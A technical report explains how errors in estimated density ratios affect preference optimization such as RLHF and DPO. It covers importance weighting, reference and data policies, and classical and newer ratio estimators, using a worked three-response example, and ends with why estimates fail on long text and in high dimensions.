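# How errors in estimated density ratios affect preference optimization

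## Preference data, density ratios and the three places a ratio enters training

Preference optimization uses comparisons to train a language model: an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. It usually comes after the model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and a common shortcut is direct preference optimization (DPO). Both involve density ratios. A density ratio is the probability that one distribution gives an item, divided by the probability that another gives it. If one model writes an answer with probability 0.5 and a second writes it with probability 0.2, the ratio of the second to the first is 0.4.

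When both models are available, dividing their probabilities for a response gives the density ratio. Often, though, nobody knows how likely the responses in a dataset were under the process that produced them, so the ratio is an estimate and has errors. How those errors affect the trained model depends on where the ratio appears in the training objective.

### Preference pairs and the reward model

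A preference pair is a prompt x, two responses to it, and a label marking which response an annotator preferred. The annotator may be a person or another language model. We write y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one.

To learn from such labels, most methods adopt the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

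P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change these probabilities, and DPO uses this fact.

The rest of this report uses a small example in which one prompt has exactly three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model pick B over A 73% of the time, C over B 73% of the time, and C over A 88% of the time.

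Real annotators may not follow this model. It rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites many studies suggesting that human choices violate its assumptions. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) proves that the model cannot represent some patterns of preference, however it is fitted. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) makes a milder change to the model, keeping the hidden reward but leaving the shape of the curve unknown instead of fixing it as logistic.

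In standard RLHF the next step is to fit a reward model, a network with parameters φ that gives each response a score. Its loss is

L_RM = −E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y⁺) − r_φ(x, y⁻) ) ]

where the average runs over the dataset. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. The loss is close to zero when the preferred response scores far above the rejected one, and it grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the scores come out in the wrong order.

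### The KL-regularized objective and DPO

RLHF then trains the policy, meaning the language model seen as a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses to a prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective, which is to maximize

E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · E_π[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

The left-hand term is the average reward of the policy's own responses. The right-hand term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a fixed reference policy π_ref, which is the average of a log density ratio. β controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference. The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model was trained and stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

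This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The solution multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then divides by Z(x) so that the results sum to 1. In the running example, if the reference gives A, B and C probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and β = 1, the solution gives them about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

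With three responses Z is a short sum. With real text it runs over every possible string, so the formula is no use for computing the policy directly. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round and solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in reward between two responses to one prompt, Z cancels. Substituting what is left into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss:

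L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) replaces a separate reward model and is usually called the implicit reward. It is high for a response that the policy makes much more likely than the reference does. If training starts from the reference, every ratio is initially 1, every implicit reward is 0 and every pair has the same loss, log 2. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of y⁺ and lowers that of y⁻, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues call this weight an importance weight, but the term has an older meaning in statistics, which is the one used below.

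### Importance weights

Suppose the samples come from a distribution Q, but the average that someone wants is an average under P. Write that average as a sum, then multiply and divide each term by Q(y):

E_P[f] = Σ P(y) f(y) = Σ Q(y) · (P(y)/Q(y)) · f(y) = E_Q[ (P/Q) f ]

This is the importance-weighting identity, and it holds for any function f with a finite average, including a training loss. The importance weight P(y)/Q(y) makes an example count for more when P produces it more often than Q does, and for less when P produces it less often. The average weight under Q is always 1.

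In the running example, the model that wrote the dataset has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model in training has reached 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

| Response | Reward | Data policy | Current policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The plain average reward of the logged responses is 0.7. The weighted average is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 2 = 1.3, which equals the average reward of the current policy and requires no new samples from it.

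Dividing by Q(y) requires Q(y) to be above zero wherever P(y) is, which is called the support condition. Violating it causes systematic error rather than noise. Suppose the data policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The weights for A and B are then 1/3 and 3/4, and the weighted average reward stays at 0.3 however much data arrives. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, therefore treat missing support as a loss of identifiability, meaning that the data no longer determine the answer.

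Language models satisfy the support condition in principle, because softmax gives every token a positive probability. Decoding settings that discard unlikely tokens before sampling can break it. A positive probability may also be tiny, so theorists often require more than support. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses coverage conditions, which bound the largest ratio between a policy and the data distribution. In the table, that largest ratio is 2.5.

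For preference data, the item to reweight is a whole labelled pair. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write its probability as a product: the probability of the prompt, the probabilities of the two responses, and the probability of the label. If prompts and annotators stay the same, their terms appear above and below the line and cancel. With μ for the data policy, the weight is

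w(x, y⁺, y⁻) = ( π(y⁺|x) / μ(y⁺|x) ) · ( π(y⁻|x) / μ(y⁻|x) )

A pair's weight does not depend on which response won. The pairs in the example use two independent draws per prompt.

| Pair | Frequency under data policy | Frequency under current policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.4 |
| A and C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| B and C | 0.12 | 0.30 | 2.5 |

In the remaining 38% of draws, both responses are identical, so the pair provides no information about preference. The pair of A and C has a weight of exactly 1, even though the probabilities of both responses have changed a lot, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

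### Data policy, reference policy, current policy

The formulas above contain three distributions over responses that are easy to confuse. The data policy μ is the distribution from which the responses in the dataset were sampled. The reference policy π_ref is the fixed model in the KL penalty or the DPO loss. The current policy π is the model in training at a given step.

In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the data-generating policy, the reference policy and the current policy are the same at the start. A supervised model generates the pairs, a frozen copy of it serves as the reference, and training begins from the same weights. Song and colleagues use separate symbols for the data distribution μ and the reference π_ref, and observe that earlier papers differ on whether to equate them. Even when the two are equal, the current policy soon diverges from them. Standard DPO is offline.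 The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes it as training on a fixed set of comparisons without drawing new samples.

Public datasets rarely fit the recipe. UltraFeedback, which is widely used, contains responses from four models picked at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, according to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025). *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses a pool of 30 models from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference data for an open reasoning model, covering 200,000 prompts, in which every chosen response came from one outside model, Qwen3 32B, and every rejected response from a much weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B. The data policy in that case is neither the reference nor a single distribution, and the model that wrote a response determines its label. The cancellation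 in the pair weight assumes two draws from one policy followed by a judgement, so it does not carry over directly.

Rafailov and colleagues foresaw part of this problem. If the supervised model behind a dataset is unavailable, they recommend training a reference model to imitate the preferred responses. This narrows the gap, but the distribution of preferred responses still differs from the one that produced the pairs.

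### When a ratio can be computed and when someone must estimate it

The probability a language model assigns to a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the log-probability is a sum over tokens, which can be computed in one pass through the network. If both models in a ratio are available, the log-ratio is one sum minus the other. For its DPO experiments, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed the reference log-probabilities in a single pass over all the pairs before the first update and kept no reference model in memory afterwards. One variant in the same paper divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, which gives a per-token average instead of the log density ratio of the whole response.

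The ratio inside DPO can nearly always be computed exactly, because the developer chose the reference model and has it on disk. That does not mean the chosen reference is the right one.

The denominator of an importance weight can be hard to compute. Ackermann and colleagues can compute theirs because they sampled the data from their own supervised model, and they list the need for that model's probabilities as a limitation of their method. For a mixture, the density of a response is the weighted average of its densities under all the component models, so a single closed model in the pool, such as GPT-4 in UltraFeedback, prevents the calculation. Xu and colleagues recommend using the true policy if it is known, otherwise a well-trained external model if the dataset has one, and failing that, a model fitted to the observed responses by supervised fine-tuning.

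Prompts and annotators can shift as well as responses. Users of a deployed model may ask different questions from those in the dataset, and there is no formula for the probability of a human prompt. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* assumes that training prompts match the target distribution, with importance weighting as the fallback if they do not. If the annotators change, the label probabilities no longer cancel in the pair weight, so the ratio must also compare how likely each group is to give the label. In all these cases the ratio has to be estimated from samples, most often with a classifier trained to tell the two sources apart.

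### Three places for a ratio

A ratio can multiply the loss as a weight. The objective is then E_μ[ w · ℓ ], where ℓ is the ordinary loss on a pair and w is treated as a constant when taking the gradient. Ackermann and colleagues weight the reward-model loss this way, so that the reward model fits best on the responses the current policy tends to generate. In the running example, a BC pair would count 2.5 times and an AB pair 0.4 times. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights the DPO loss by the current policy's probabilities alone, without dividing by the data policy's. This avoids the unknown denominator, but Ackermann and colleagues show that it gives a correct importance weight only if the data policy was uniform.

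A ratio can also appear inside the loss, as the log-ratio in DPO. Suppose the data policy in the example is also the reference policy, and β = 1. Taking logarithms of the three weights, 0.4, 1 and 2.5, gives implicit rewards of −0.92, 0 and 0.92. The true rewards are one unit apart, so the current policy has nearly learned them. It implies that B beats A 71% of the time, compared with a true rate of 73%. If the reference and data policies differ, the weight and the DPO ratio still share a numerator, but the weight divides by μ and the DPO ratio divides by π_ref. An error in μ therefore changes how much a pair counts, while an error in π_ref changes the implicit reward.

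Finally, training can learn the ratio itself. Higuchi and Suzuki fit the ratio between the distributions of preferred and unpreferred responses, and write it in terms of the policy so that a good fit yields a trained model. In the example, when pairs are drawn from the data policy, the winner is A, B or C with probabilities of about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.30, and the loser is A, B or C with probabilities of about 0.65, 0.26 and 0.10. The ratio of winners to losers is therefore 0.55 for A, 1.3 for B and 3.2 for C. Such ratios can grow without limit when some kind of response is rare among the losers. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026), from the Japanese company NTT, replaces the denominator with a mixture of both distributions, which keeps the ratio bounded.

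DPO falls partly under each of the last two cases. In *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) rewrite its loss as log(1 + R), where R is the policy's estimate of the odds that the label is reversed. For the label B over A, the true odds of reversal are 0.37 and the current policy's R is 0.40, so training moves R toward 0.37. A theorem in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also describes the DPO optimum as the reference policy adjusted by the ratio of the chosen to the rejected distribution.

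The Olmo 3 data give a concrete example of that ratio. If we ignore some filtering of the chosen responses and assume that the two Qwen models generate responses independently, the odds that y₁ is chosen and y₂ rejected, rather than the reverse, are the large model's probability of y₁ times the small model's probability of y₂, divided by the same product with the responses swapped. The implicit reward that fits those odds exactly is, up to a constant for each prompt, the log density ratio of Qwen3 32B to Qwen3 0.6B. The loss fits this ratio without anyone computing it during training, and the resulting policy is the reference multiplied by a power of the ratio.

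## How density ratios are estimated

When the numerator, the denominator or both can't be computed, a density ratio has to be estimated from samples. An estimator takes n_P items drawn from a distribution P and n_Q items drawn from a distribution Q, and produces an estimate r(x) of the true ratio r*(x) = P(x)/Q(x). In preference optimization, P is typically the current policy and Q is the data policy. Most of the methods predate language models and come from statistics, where an item was a point with a few numerical coordinates.

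In the running example, the data policy's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the current policy's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so a correct estimator with enough samples should return ratios of 0.4, 1 and 2.5.

### Dividing one fitted density by another

The obvious method is to fit a density to each set of samples and divide one density by the other. With three possible responses, this means counting how often each one appears in each set, which works well. For continuous data, the standard tool is the kernel density estimator, which centers a small Gaussian on each sample and averages these Gaussians.

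Dividing by a fitted density can turn a small absolute error into a large error in the ratio. If Q(x) is 0.001 and the fitted value is 0.0002, the ratio comes out five times too large. Izbicki, Lee and Schafer (2014), in *High-Dimensional Density Ratio Estimation with Extensions to Approximate Likelihood Computation*, found an extreme case in sky survey data when they tried to reweight 5,000 galaxies with known redshifts to resemble 5,000 others, using ten photometric measurements per galaxy. The fitted density of the labelled galaxies was so close to zero at many points that the ratios came out infinite, so they left the method out of their comparison.

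Estimating two densities separately can also be much harder than estimating their ratio. Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009), in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, drew samples from two Gaussians with the same spread and centres one unit apart along a single coordinate, x₁. The true ratio, exp(x₁ − ½), depends only on that coordinate, however many others there are. Kernel density estimation has to model all of them, and its error rose steeply as the number of dimensions increased from 1 to 20. Three methods that estimate the ratio without estimating the densities (a classifier, KLIEP and uLSIF, all described below) had much smaller errors.

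### Turning a classifier into a ratio

The most common direct method trains a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. Pool the samples, and label those from P with 1 and those from Q with 0. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a pooled item x came from P is

c(x) = n_P · P(x) / ( n_P · P(x) + n_Q · Q(x) )

Dividing c by 1 − c cancels the denominator and leaves the odds, (n_P/n_Q) · P(x)/Q(x). The ratio is therefore

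r(x) = (n_Q/n_P) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

Suppose the pool holds 500 responses from the current policy and 1,000 from the data policy. Response C appears about 250 times from the current policy and 200 times from the data policy. A good classifier gives C a probability of 250/450 of coming from the current policy, or odds of 1.25, and multiplying by the correction n_Q/n_P = 2 gives a ratio of 2.5. Without the correction, every ratio would be half its correct value. This only rescales a weighted loss, but it matters if the weights are capped at a fixed maximum.

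The classifier minimizes the logistic loss, which adds up −log c(x) over the samples from P and −log(1 − c(x)) over those from Q. Any classification software can do this, and cross-validation can choose the settings. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011), in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence*, cite a stronger argument for logistic regression. If the model is correct, the method has the lowest large-sample variance in a broad class of estimators. This guarantee fails when the model is misspecified, meaning that no parameter values match the truth, which they expect to be usual in practice.

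To estimate the ratio well, the classifier has to output accurate probabilities, which is a stricter requirement than guessing correctly. An item with c = 0.99 has odds of 99, and one with c = 0.999 has odds of 999. Outputting one of these values instead of the other changes the ratio tenfold but changes the loss on an item from P by less than 0.01.

### Fitting the ratio itself

If r were correct, r(x)Q(x) would equal P(x). The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP, 2008) therefore treats r(x)Q(x) as a model of P and minimizes the KL divergence from P to that model. Only one term of the divergence depends on r, so KLIEP maximizes the average of log r over the samples from P, while keeping r nonnegative and its average over the samples from Q equal to 1. Without the constraint on the average, raising r everywhere would always improve the objective.

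In the example, this means maximizing 0.2 log r_A + 0.3 log r_B + 0.5 log r_C subject to 0.5 r_A + 0.3 r_B + 0.2 r_C = 1. The solution is r_A = 0.4, r_B = 1 and r_C = 2.5. For continuous data, r is usually modelled as a weighted sum of Gaussian functions centred on samples from P, because the ratio tends to be large there and the model needs the most detail where it is large.

Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), from Kanamori and colleagues, minimizes the squared error ½E_Q[(r − r*)²]. At first sight this needs the unknown r*. Expanding the square gives

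½E_Q[r²] − E_Q[r · r*] + constant = ½E_Q[r²] − E_P[r] + constant

The importance-weighting identity turns the middle term's average under Q into an average under P, so samples are enough to estimate every term that depends on r.

If r is a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, r(x) = θ·ψ(x), the loss is quadratic in θ. LSIF also requires every entry of θ to be nonnegative, and the fast algorithm that Kanamori and colleagues devised for this version turned out to be numerically unstable. Their unconstrained version, uLSIF, drops the requirement and has a solution in one line:

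θ = (H + λI)⁻¹ h

Here H is the average of ψψᵀ over the samples from Q, h is the average of ψ over the samples from P, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large coefficients. The last step resets any negative coefficients to zero. In the paper's tests, uLSIF was about as accurate as logistic regression and about five times faster, including the time spent searching for good settings.

Kernel mean matching, which is slightly older, returns a list of weights for the samples from Q instead of a function. It chooses the weights so that averages over the weighted Q samples match plain averages over the P samples. Matching too few averages can allow wrong weights. If the responses in the example are numbered 0, 1 and 2, the current policy's average is 1.3. The correct weights reproduce this average, but so do the weights 0.7, 0 and 3.25. Matching the average of the squares as well would rule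 those out. With continuous data, no finite list of averages is guaranteed to be enough, so the method uses a kernel to match infinitely many at once.

The standard form gives no estimate at new points, so users can't choose the kernel's width by cross-validation. They often set it to the median distance between samples instead. Kanamori and colleagues did so and blamed that choice for the method's poor results in their tests.

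### One formula for the losses

Most of these methods are cases of one procedure, which Sugiyama and colleagues set out using Bregman divergences. Take any strictly convex function f and draw the straight line that touches it at r. The Bregman divergence is the height of f above that line at r*:

B_f(r*, r) = f(r*) − f(r) − f′(r)(r* − r)

It is zero when r equals r* and positive otherwise. Now average it under Q. The term f(r*) doesn't depend on the estimate, and E_Q[f′(r) r*] becomes E_P[f′(r)] by the same step as in LSIF. What remains is a loss that needs only samples:

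J_f(r) = E_Q[ r f′(r) − f(r) ] − E_P[ f′(r) ]

LSIF uses f(t) = ½(t − 1)², so f′(t) = t − 1 and r f′(r) − f(r) simplifies to ½r² − ½. The loss is then ½E_Q[r²] − E_P[r] plus a constant, as before.

For the classifier, set f(t) = t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t). Its derivative is log( t/(1 + t) ), and r f′(r) − f(r) simplifies to log(1 + r). The loss is

E_Q[ log(1 + r) ] − E_P[ log( r/(1 + r) ) ]

Substituting c = r/(1 + r) turns this into the logistic loss, −E_P[log c] − E_Q[log(1 − c)]. The loss needs no correction for sample size because it averages each set of samples separately. Both *Non-Negative Bregman Divergence Minimization for Deep Direct Density Ratio Estimation* (2020) and *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025) misprint the first term of the formula as log t instead of t log t, which makes the function concave.

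KLIEP corresponds to f(t) = t log t − t, with its added constraint on the average. Kernel mean matching gives the same answer as uLSIF without a penalty if both use kernels centred on the samples from Q. Choosing f(t) = −√t gives the balanced Hellinger risk, which Liu and Guo (2026) use as the loss in *Hellinger Decision Trees for Density Ratio Estimation*. DPO also belongs to this family, and *BSO* (2026), a paper on safety alignment, credits Kim and colleagues with connecting DPO to the logistic case.

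With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every choice of f gives the true ratio. Otherwise, the choice determines how heavily the fit penalizes different errors. For small errors, the divergence is about ½f″(r)(r* − r)². The last column of the table uses this approximation to compare the penalty for a 10% error at a ratio of 10 with the penalty at a ratio of 1.

| Estimator | f(t) | Loss, up to a constant | Cost of a 10% error at ratio 10, relative to ratio 1 |
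|---|---|---|---|
| LSIF, uLSIF | ½(t − 1)² | ½E_Q[r²] − E_P[r] | 100 |
| KLIEP | t log t − t | E_Q[r] − E_P[log r] | 10 |
| Hellinger | −√t | ½E_Q[√r] + ½E_P[1/√r] | 3.2 |
| Logistic classifier | t log t − (1 + t) log(1 + t) | E_Q[log(1 + r)] − E_P[log(r/(1 + r))] | 1.8 |

Squared error emphasizes the largest ratios when fitting. This can be useful because they are also the largest importance weights, but it lets a few unusual items dominate. Sugiyama and colleagues proposed a robust alternative based on Basu's power divergence, a family whose adjustable exponent gives KLIEP at one end and LSIF at the other. The framework is still in use. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the squared, KL, logistic and Basu losses as options, and *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression* (2025) adds the Itakura–Saito divergence,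 which its authors believe is new to ratio estimation.

Any choice of f can lead to overfitting. KLIEP's loss favors high values of r at samples from P and low values at samples from Q. A large neural network can lower this loss by raising r sharply at each P sample and keeping it low everywhere else. *Unified Perspective on Probability Divergence via Maximum Likelihood Density Ratio Estimation* (2022) describes the end result as a set of infinitely narrow spikes, which can appear even when the two distributions cover the same region.

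### Newer estimators for many coordinates

KLIEP and uLSIF usually model the ratio as a weighted sum of fixed basis functions, and the number of functions they need grows quickly with the number of dimensions, d. According to *Projection Pursuit Density Ratio Estimation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reaching an approximation error of ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^(d/s) functions, where s measures how smooth the ratio is. With ε = 0.1 and s = 2, that is about 10 functions for two dimensions and 100,000 for ten. Adding functions also raises the variance of the estimate. In the paper's experiments, both methods recovered the shape of the ratio in two dimensions but not in ten.

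Their alternative builds the ratio as a product of one-dimensional curves:

r(x) ≈ f₁(a₁·x) · f₂(a₂·x) · … · f_K(a_K·x)

Each a_k is a direction in the data, and each f_k is a curve along that direction. The procedure starts with a ratio of 1 everywhere. At each step, it keeps the earlier factors fixed and searches for the direction and curve that most reduce the LSIF loss. Once the direction is fixed, the curve's coefficients have a closed-form solution much like uLSIF's. The Gaussian test of Kanamori and colleagues would need only one factor, since the true ratio varies along one direction.

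Liu and Guo estimate log r with a sum of decision trees. Each tree splits the data into regions and gives each region the value 2(a − b)/(a + b), where a and b are the weighted shares of the P and Q samples inside it. Suppose a region of the first tree holds 30% of the P samples and 10% of the Q samples. Its value is 1, close to the correct value of log 3 ≈ 1.1. Later trees correct the remaining error, each scaled by a learning rate. The main advance is a guarantee for the model the algorithm returns, instead of for an ideal minimizer that training might never reach. The guarantee also allows ratios without an upper limit. The error still shrinks more slowly when d is larger, and the stated rate depends on an assumption about how much progress each tree makes.

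These methods need each item as a list of numbers, so applying them to responses would require converting the text into embeddings first. Two responses with different density ratios could have nearly identical embeddings.

### Distributions that are far apart

When P and Q barely overlap, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly while its odds are badly wrong. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this the density chasm and proposed crossing it in steps. They create intermediate distributions p₁, …, p_{m−1} between P and Q, and write the ratio as a product in which everything between the ends cancels:

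P/Q = (P/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (p_{m−1}/Q)

The intermediate distributions exist only as datasets. For continuous data, Rhodes and colleagues pair a random item from P with one from Q and blend them, using more of the Q item at each step. For discrete data, they cut both items into blocks and replace the P item's blocks one at a time with blocks from the Q item. A logistic classifier learns the ratio between each pair of neighbouring datasets, and the sum of the estimated log ratios is the estimated log ratio between P and Q. The classifiers share most of one network but have separate output layers.

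In a one-dimensional test with 10,000 samples from each distribution, P was a Gaussian a million times narrower than Q. A single classifier gave an estimate far from the correct one, even though its model had the correct form and only one parameter to fit. The chain's estimate from the same samples was almost exact.

Rhodes and colleagues thought the method was especially promising for language because it handles discrete data. But replacing blocks may suit text poorly. The links only work well if neighbouring datasets are hard to tell apart, and a response that opens with one answer and finishes with another is often easy to recognize as spliced.

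The chain itself also has a problem, because each classifier trains on two neighbouring datasets but the final product evaluates all of them at the same point. Rhodes and colleagues noticed this mismatch but found that it did no harm in their experiments, and guessed that the shared network helped. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, showed that it can do harm, using two narrow Gaussians centred at −1 and 1 with three intermediate datasets. All four classifiers were accurate on samples from the denominators they had trained on, but they and their product were wrong on samples from P and Q. Rhodes and both of his telescoping co-authors also co-wrote this paper, so it partly corrects their own work.

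Their replacement is a single classifier with a class for P, a class for Q and one for each auxiliary distribution. It gives every class a score h, and the softmax function, weighted by the share of each class in the data, turns the scores into probabilities. At the optimum these match the true class probabilities. Dividing the probability for P by the probability for Q cancels the shared denominator and the class shares, which leaves

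log( P(x)/Q(x) ) = h_P(x) − h_Q(x)

This holds wherever any of the distributions has positive density, and every score is trained on samples from all the classes. In the two-Gaussian example, adding one broad auxiliary distribution made the estimate much better. The result assumes a fully flexible classifier, and the auxiliary distributions must overlap with both P and Q. For text, this requires a source of responses similar to those from both policies.

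### Text: a fine-tuned stand-in or a classifier

When the data policy is unknown, the practical options are usually to model it or to train a classifier to distinguish its responses from those of the other policy in the ratio. Direct comparisons of the two methods on preference data are hard to find, but we can infer much about their errors from how they work.

Developers model the data policy by fine-tuning a language model on all the responses in the dataset, including the rejected ones, with the ordinary next-token loss. The fine-tuned model, μ̂, assigns a probability to any response. Dividing the current policy's exact probability for a response by μ̂'s probability for it gives an importance weight. This is the quotient method, except that only the denominator is estimated and a language model is far better suited to text than a sum of Gaussians.

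The error in the log-weight is log(μ/μ̂), the sum of the errors in each token's log-probability. Chen and colleagues warn that these per-token errors add up along a sequence, and that taking logarithms doesn't by itself keep the total small. If the stand-in's log-probabilities are too low by 0.01 per token, a response of 300 tokens gets a weight about 20 times too large. A pair's weight is the product of two such ratios.

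The direction of the error depends on which responses the stand-in scores. On fresh responses from the data policy, log-weights come out too high on average, because the average of log(μ/μ̂) is the KL divergence from μ to μ̂, which is never negative. The responses that need weights are normally the ones used for fine-tuning. The stand-in may have memorized these and overstate their probability, which makes the weights too low. Fitting the stand-in on one half of the dataset and scoring the other half avoids this memorization problem.

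The classifier compares the dataset's responses with new samples from the current policy and estimates the ratio for a whole response at once, without needing probabilities from either model. It typically errs by relying on the features that most easily separate the two sources, such as length or formatting, and missing subtler differences. In the running example, a classifier that could only distinguish A from B and C would give B and C the same ratio, 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, when the true values are 1 and 2.5. Such errors make the weights more similar, whereas accumulated token errors tend to spread them out. An overfitted classifier can also produce extreme weights. Chen and colleagues hold that the classifier's output needs a separate calibration check before it is used as a ratio.

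A classifier that reads both the prompt and the response estimates the ratio of their joint probabilities. Chen and colleagues note that this must be divided by the ratio for the prompt to get the conditional ratio. Without this division, if coding questions are twice as common in the dataset as among the new samples, every answer to a coding question gets half the weight it should. Sampling new responses to the dataset's own prompts, in the same proportions, makes the prompt ratio 1, so the division is unnecessary.

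A single stand-in for the data policy can be used throughout training because the data policy never changes. A classifier becomes less accurate as the current policy changes, so it needs further training on new samples.

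## Why ratio estimates fail in high dimensions and on long text

A weighted average can go wrong in two ways. The estimated ratio can differ from the true one, and a perfectly accurate ratio can still make the average too noisy to use. Write r̂ for the estimate and f for the quantity someone wants to average, such as a loss. Then

(average of r̂·f over the dataset) − E_P[f] = E_Q[ (r̂ − r*)·f ] + sampling noise

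The first term on the right is the estimation error, which doesn't depend on how many responses the dataset holds. Part of it is bias, the error that would remain after averaging over many refits of the ratio on fresh samples. The rest is variance, which comes from the particular samples used in the fit. The sampling noise shrinks as the dataset grows, but uneven weights make it larger, and it is present even when r̂ equals r*.

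In the running example, a classifier that could not distinguish B from C gave the weights 0.4, 1.6 and 1.6. These make the weighted average reward 1.12 instead of 1.3, and logging more responses won't correct the error. The correct weights, 0.4, 1 and 2.5, give 1.3 on average but have a second moment (the average squared weight) of 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.63, compared with 1 for equal weights. By the usual approximation, 1,000 responses with the correct weights are about as informative as 1,000/1.63 ≈ 610 equally weighted ones. The classifier's weights have a second moment of only 1.36, so they look better than the correct weights by this measure.

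### The density chasm

In the one-dimensional test by Rhodes and colleagues described above, a single classifier failed even though its model had the correct form. P and Q were Gaussians centred at zero, with standard deviations of 10⁻⁶ and 1, so the true log-ratio has the form b − w·x². Rhodes and colleagues fixed b at its correct value and searched a grid of values for w, so poor optimization did not cause the failure either.

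The estimate fails because a gap separates the samples from P and Q. Nearly all the samples from P lie within 0.000004 of zero. A sample from Q has about a 3 in a million chance of landing in that range, so 10,000 samples from Q will probably include none there. The nearest sample from Q is typically about 0.0001 from zero. Any w that puts the classifier's boundary in this gap separates the two sets almost perfectly. The true boundary is at about 0.000005, but a w that is 100 times too small moves it to 0.00005, which is still in the gap. With that w, a sample from Q that landed at 0.00001 would get a weight of about 600,000, when its true weight is practically zero.

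The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially, and the telescoping chain of classifiers did better with 100 samples than the single classifier did with 100,000. Other common losses had the same problem.

Rhodes and colleagues found that density-ratio estimates typically start to fail when the KL divergence from P to Q exceeds about 20 nats, where one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7 in probability. This threshold is a rule of thumb, and their example has a divergence of only 13.3 nats. They also cite theoretical work showing that the number of samples needed to estimate a large divergence grows exponentially with the number of nats. At 20 nats, the exponential factor e²⁰ is about 485 million. Two language models reach 20 nats on a 500-token response if they differ by an average of 0.04 nats per token.

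Kitazawa (2024), in *Bounds on L_p Errors in Density Ratio Estimation via f-Divergence Loss Functions*, proved that the error depends on the divergence for a broad class of losses. The main step is short. By the importance-weighting identity, E_Q[r*²] equals E_P[r*], and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so

E_Q[r*²] = E_P[ exp(log r*) ] ≥ exp( KL(P‖Q) )

The root-mean-square size of the ratio is therefore at least e^(KL/2), and the lower bound on the error contains the same factor. Increasing the KL divergence by 10 nats multiplies this factor by about 150. In tests on five-dimensional data, Kitazawa found that as the divergence increased from 1 to 14 nats, the average absolute error rose mildly while the root-mean-square error rose steeply. The error is mostly in the few largest ratios, which are also the largest importance weights.

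### How many samples a high-dimensional ratio needs

Density ratios are harder to estimate in higher dimensions, even when the divergence stays the same. When Kitazawa held the divergence at 3 nats and raised the number of coordinates from 50 to 100 and 200, every measure of error went up.

If all we know about a density is that it satisfies a Lipschitz condition, which limits how steeply it can change, the standard rate at which the estimation error falls with the number of samples N is N^(−1/(d+2)) in d dimensions, according to *Breaking the curse of dimensionality in structured density estimation* (2024). For density ratios, *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) gives a minimax rate for the mean squared error, meaning the best rate that any method can guarantee for the hardest ratio in a class. This rate is N^(−2β/(2β+d)), where β is roughly the number of derivatives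 the ratio has. When β = 1, its square root is N^(−1/(d+2)), the same as the rate for densities.

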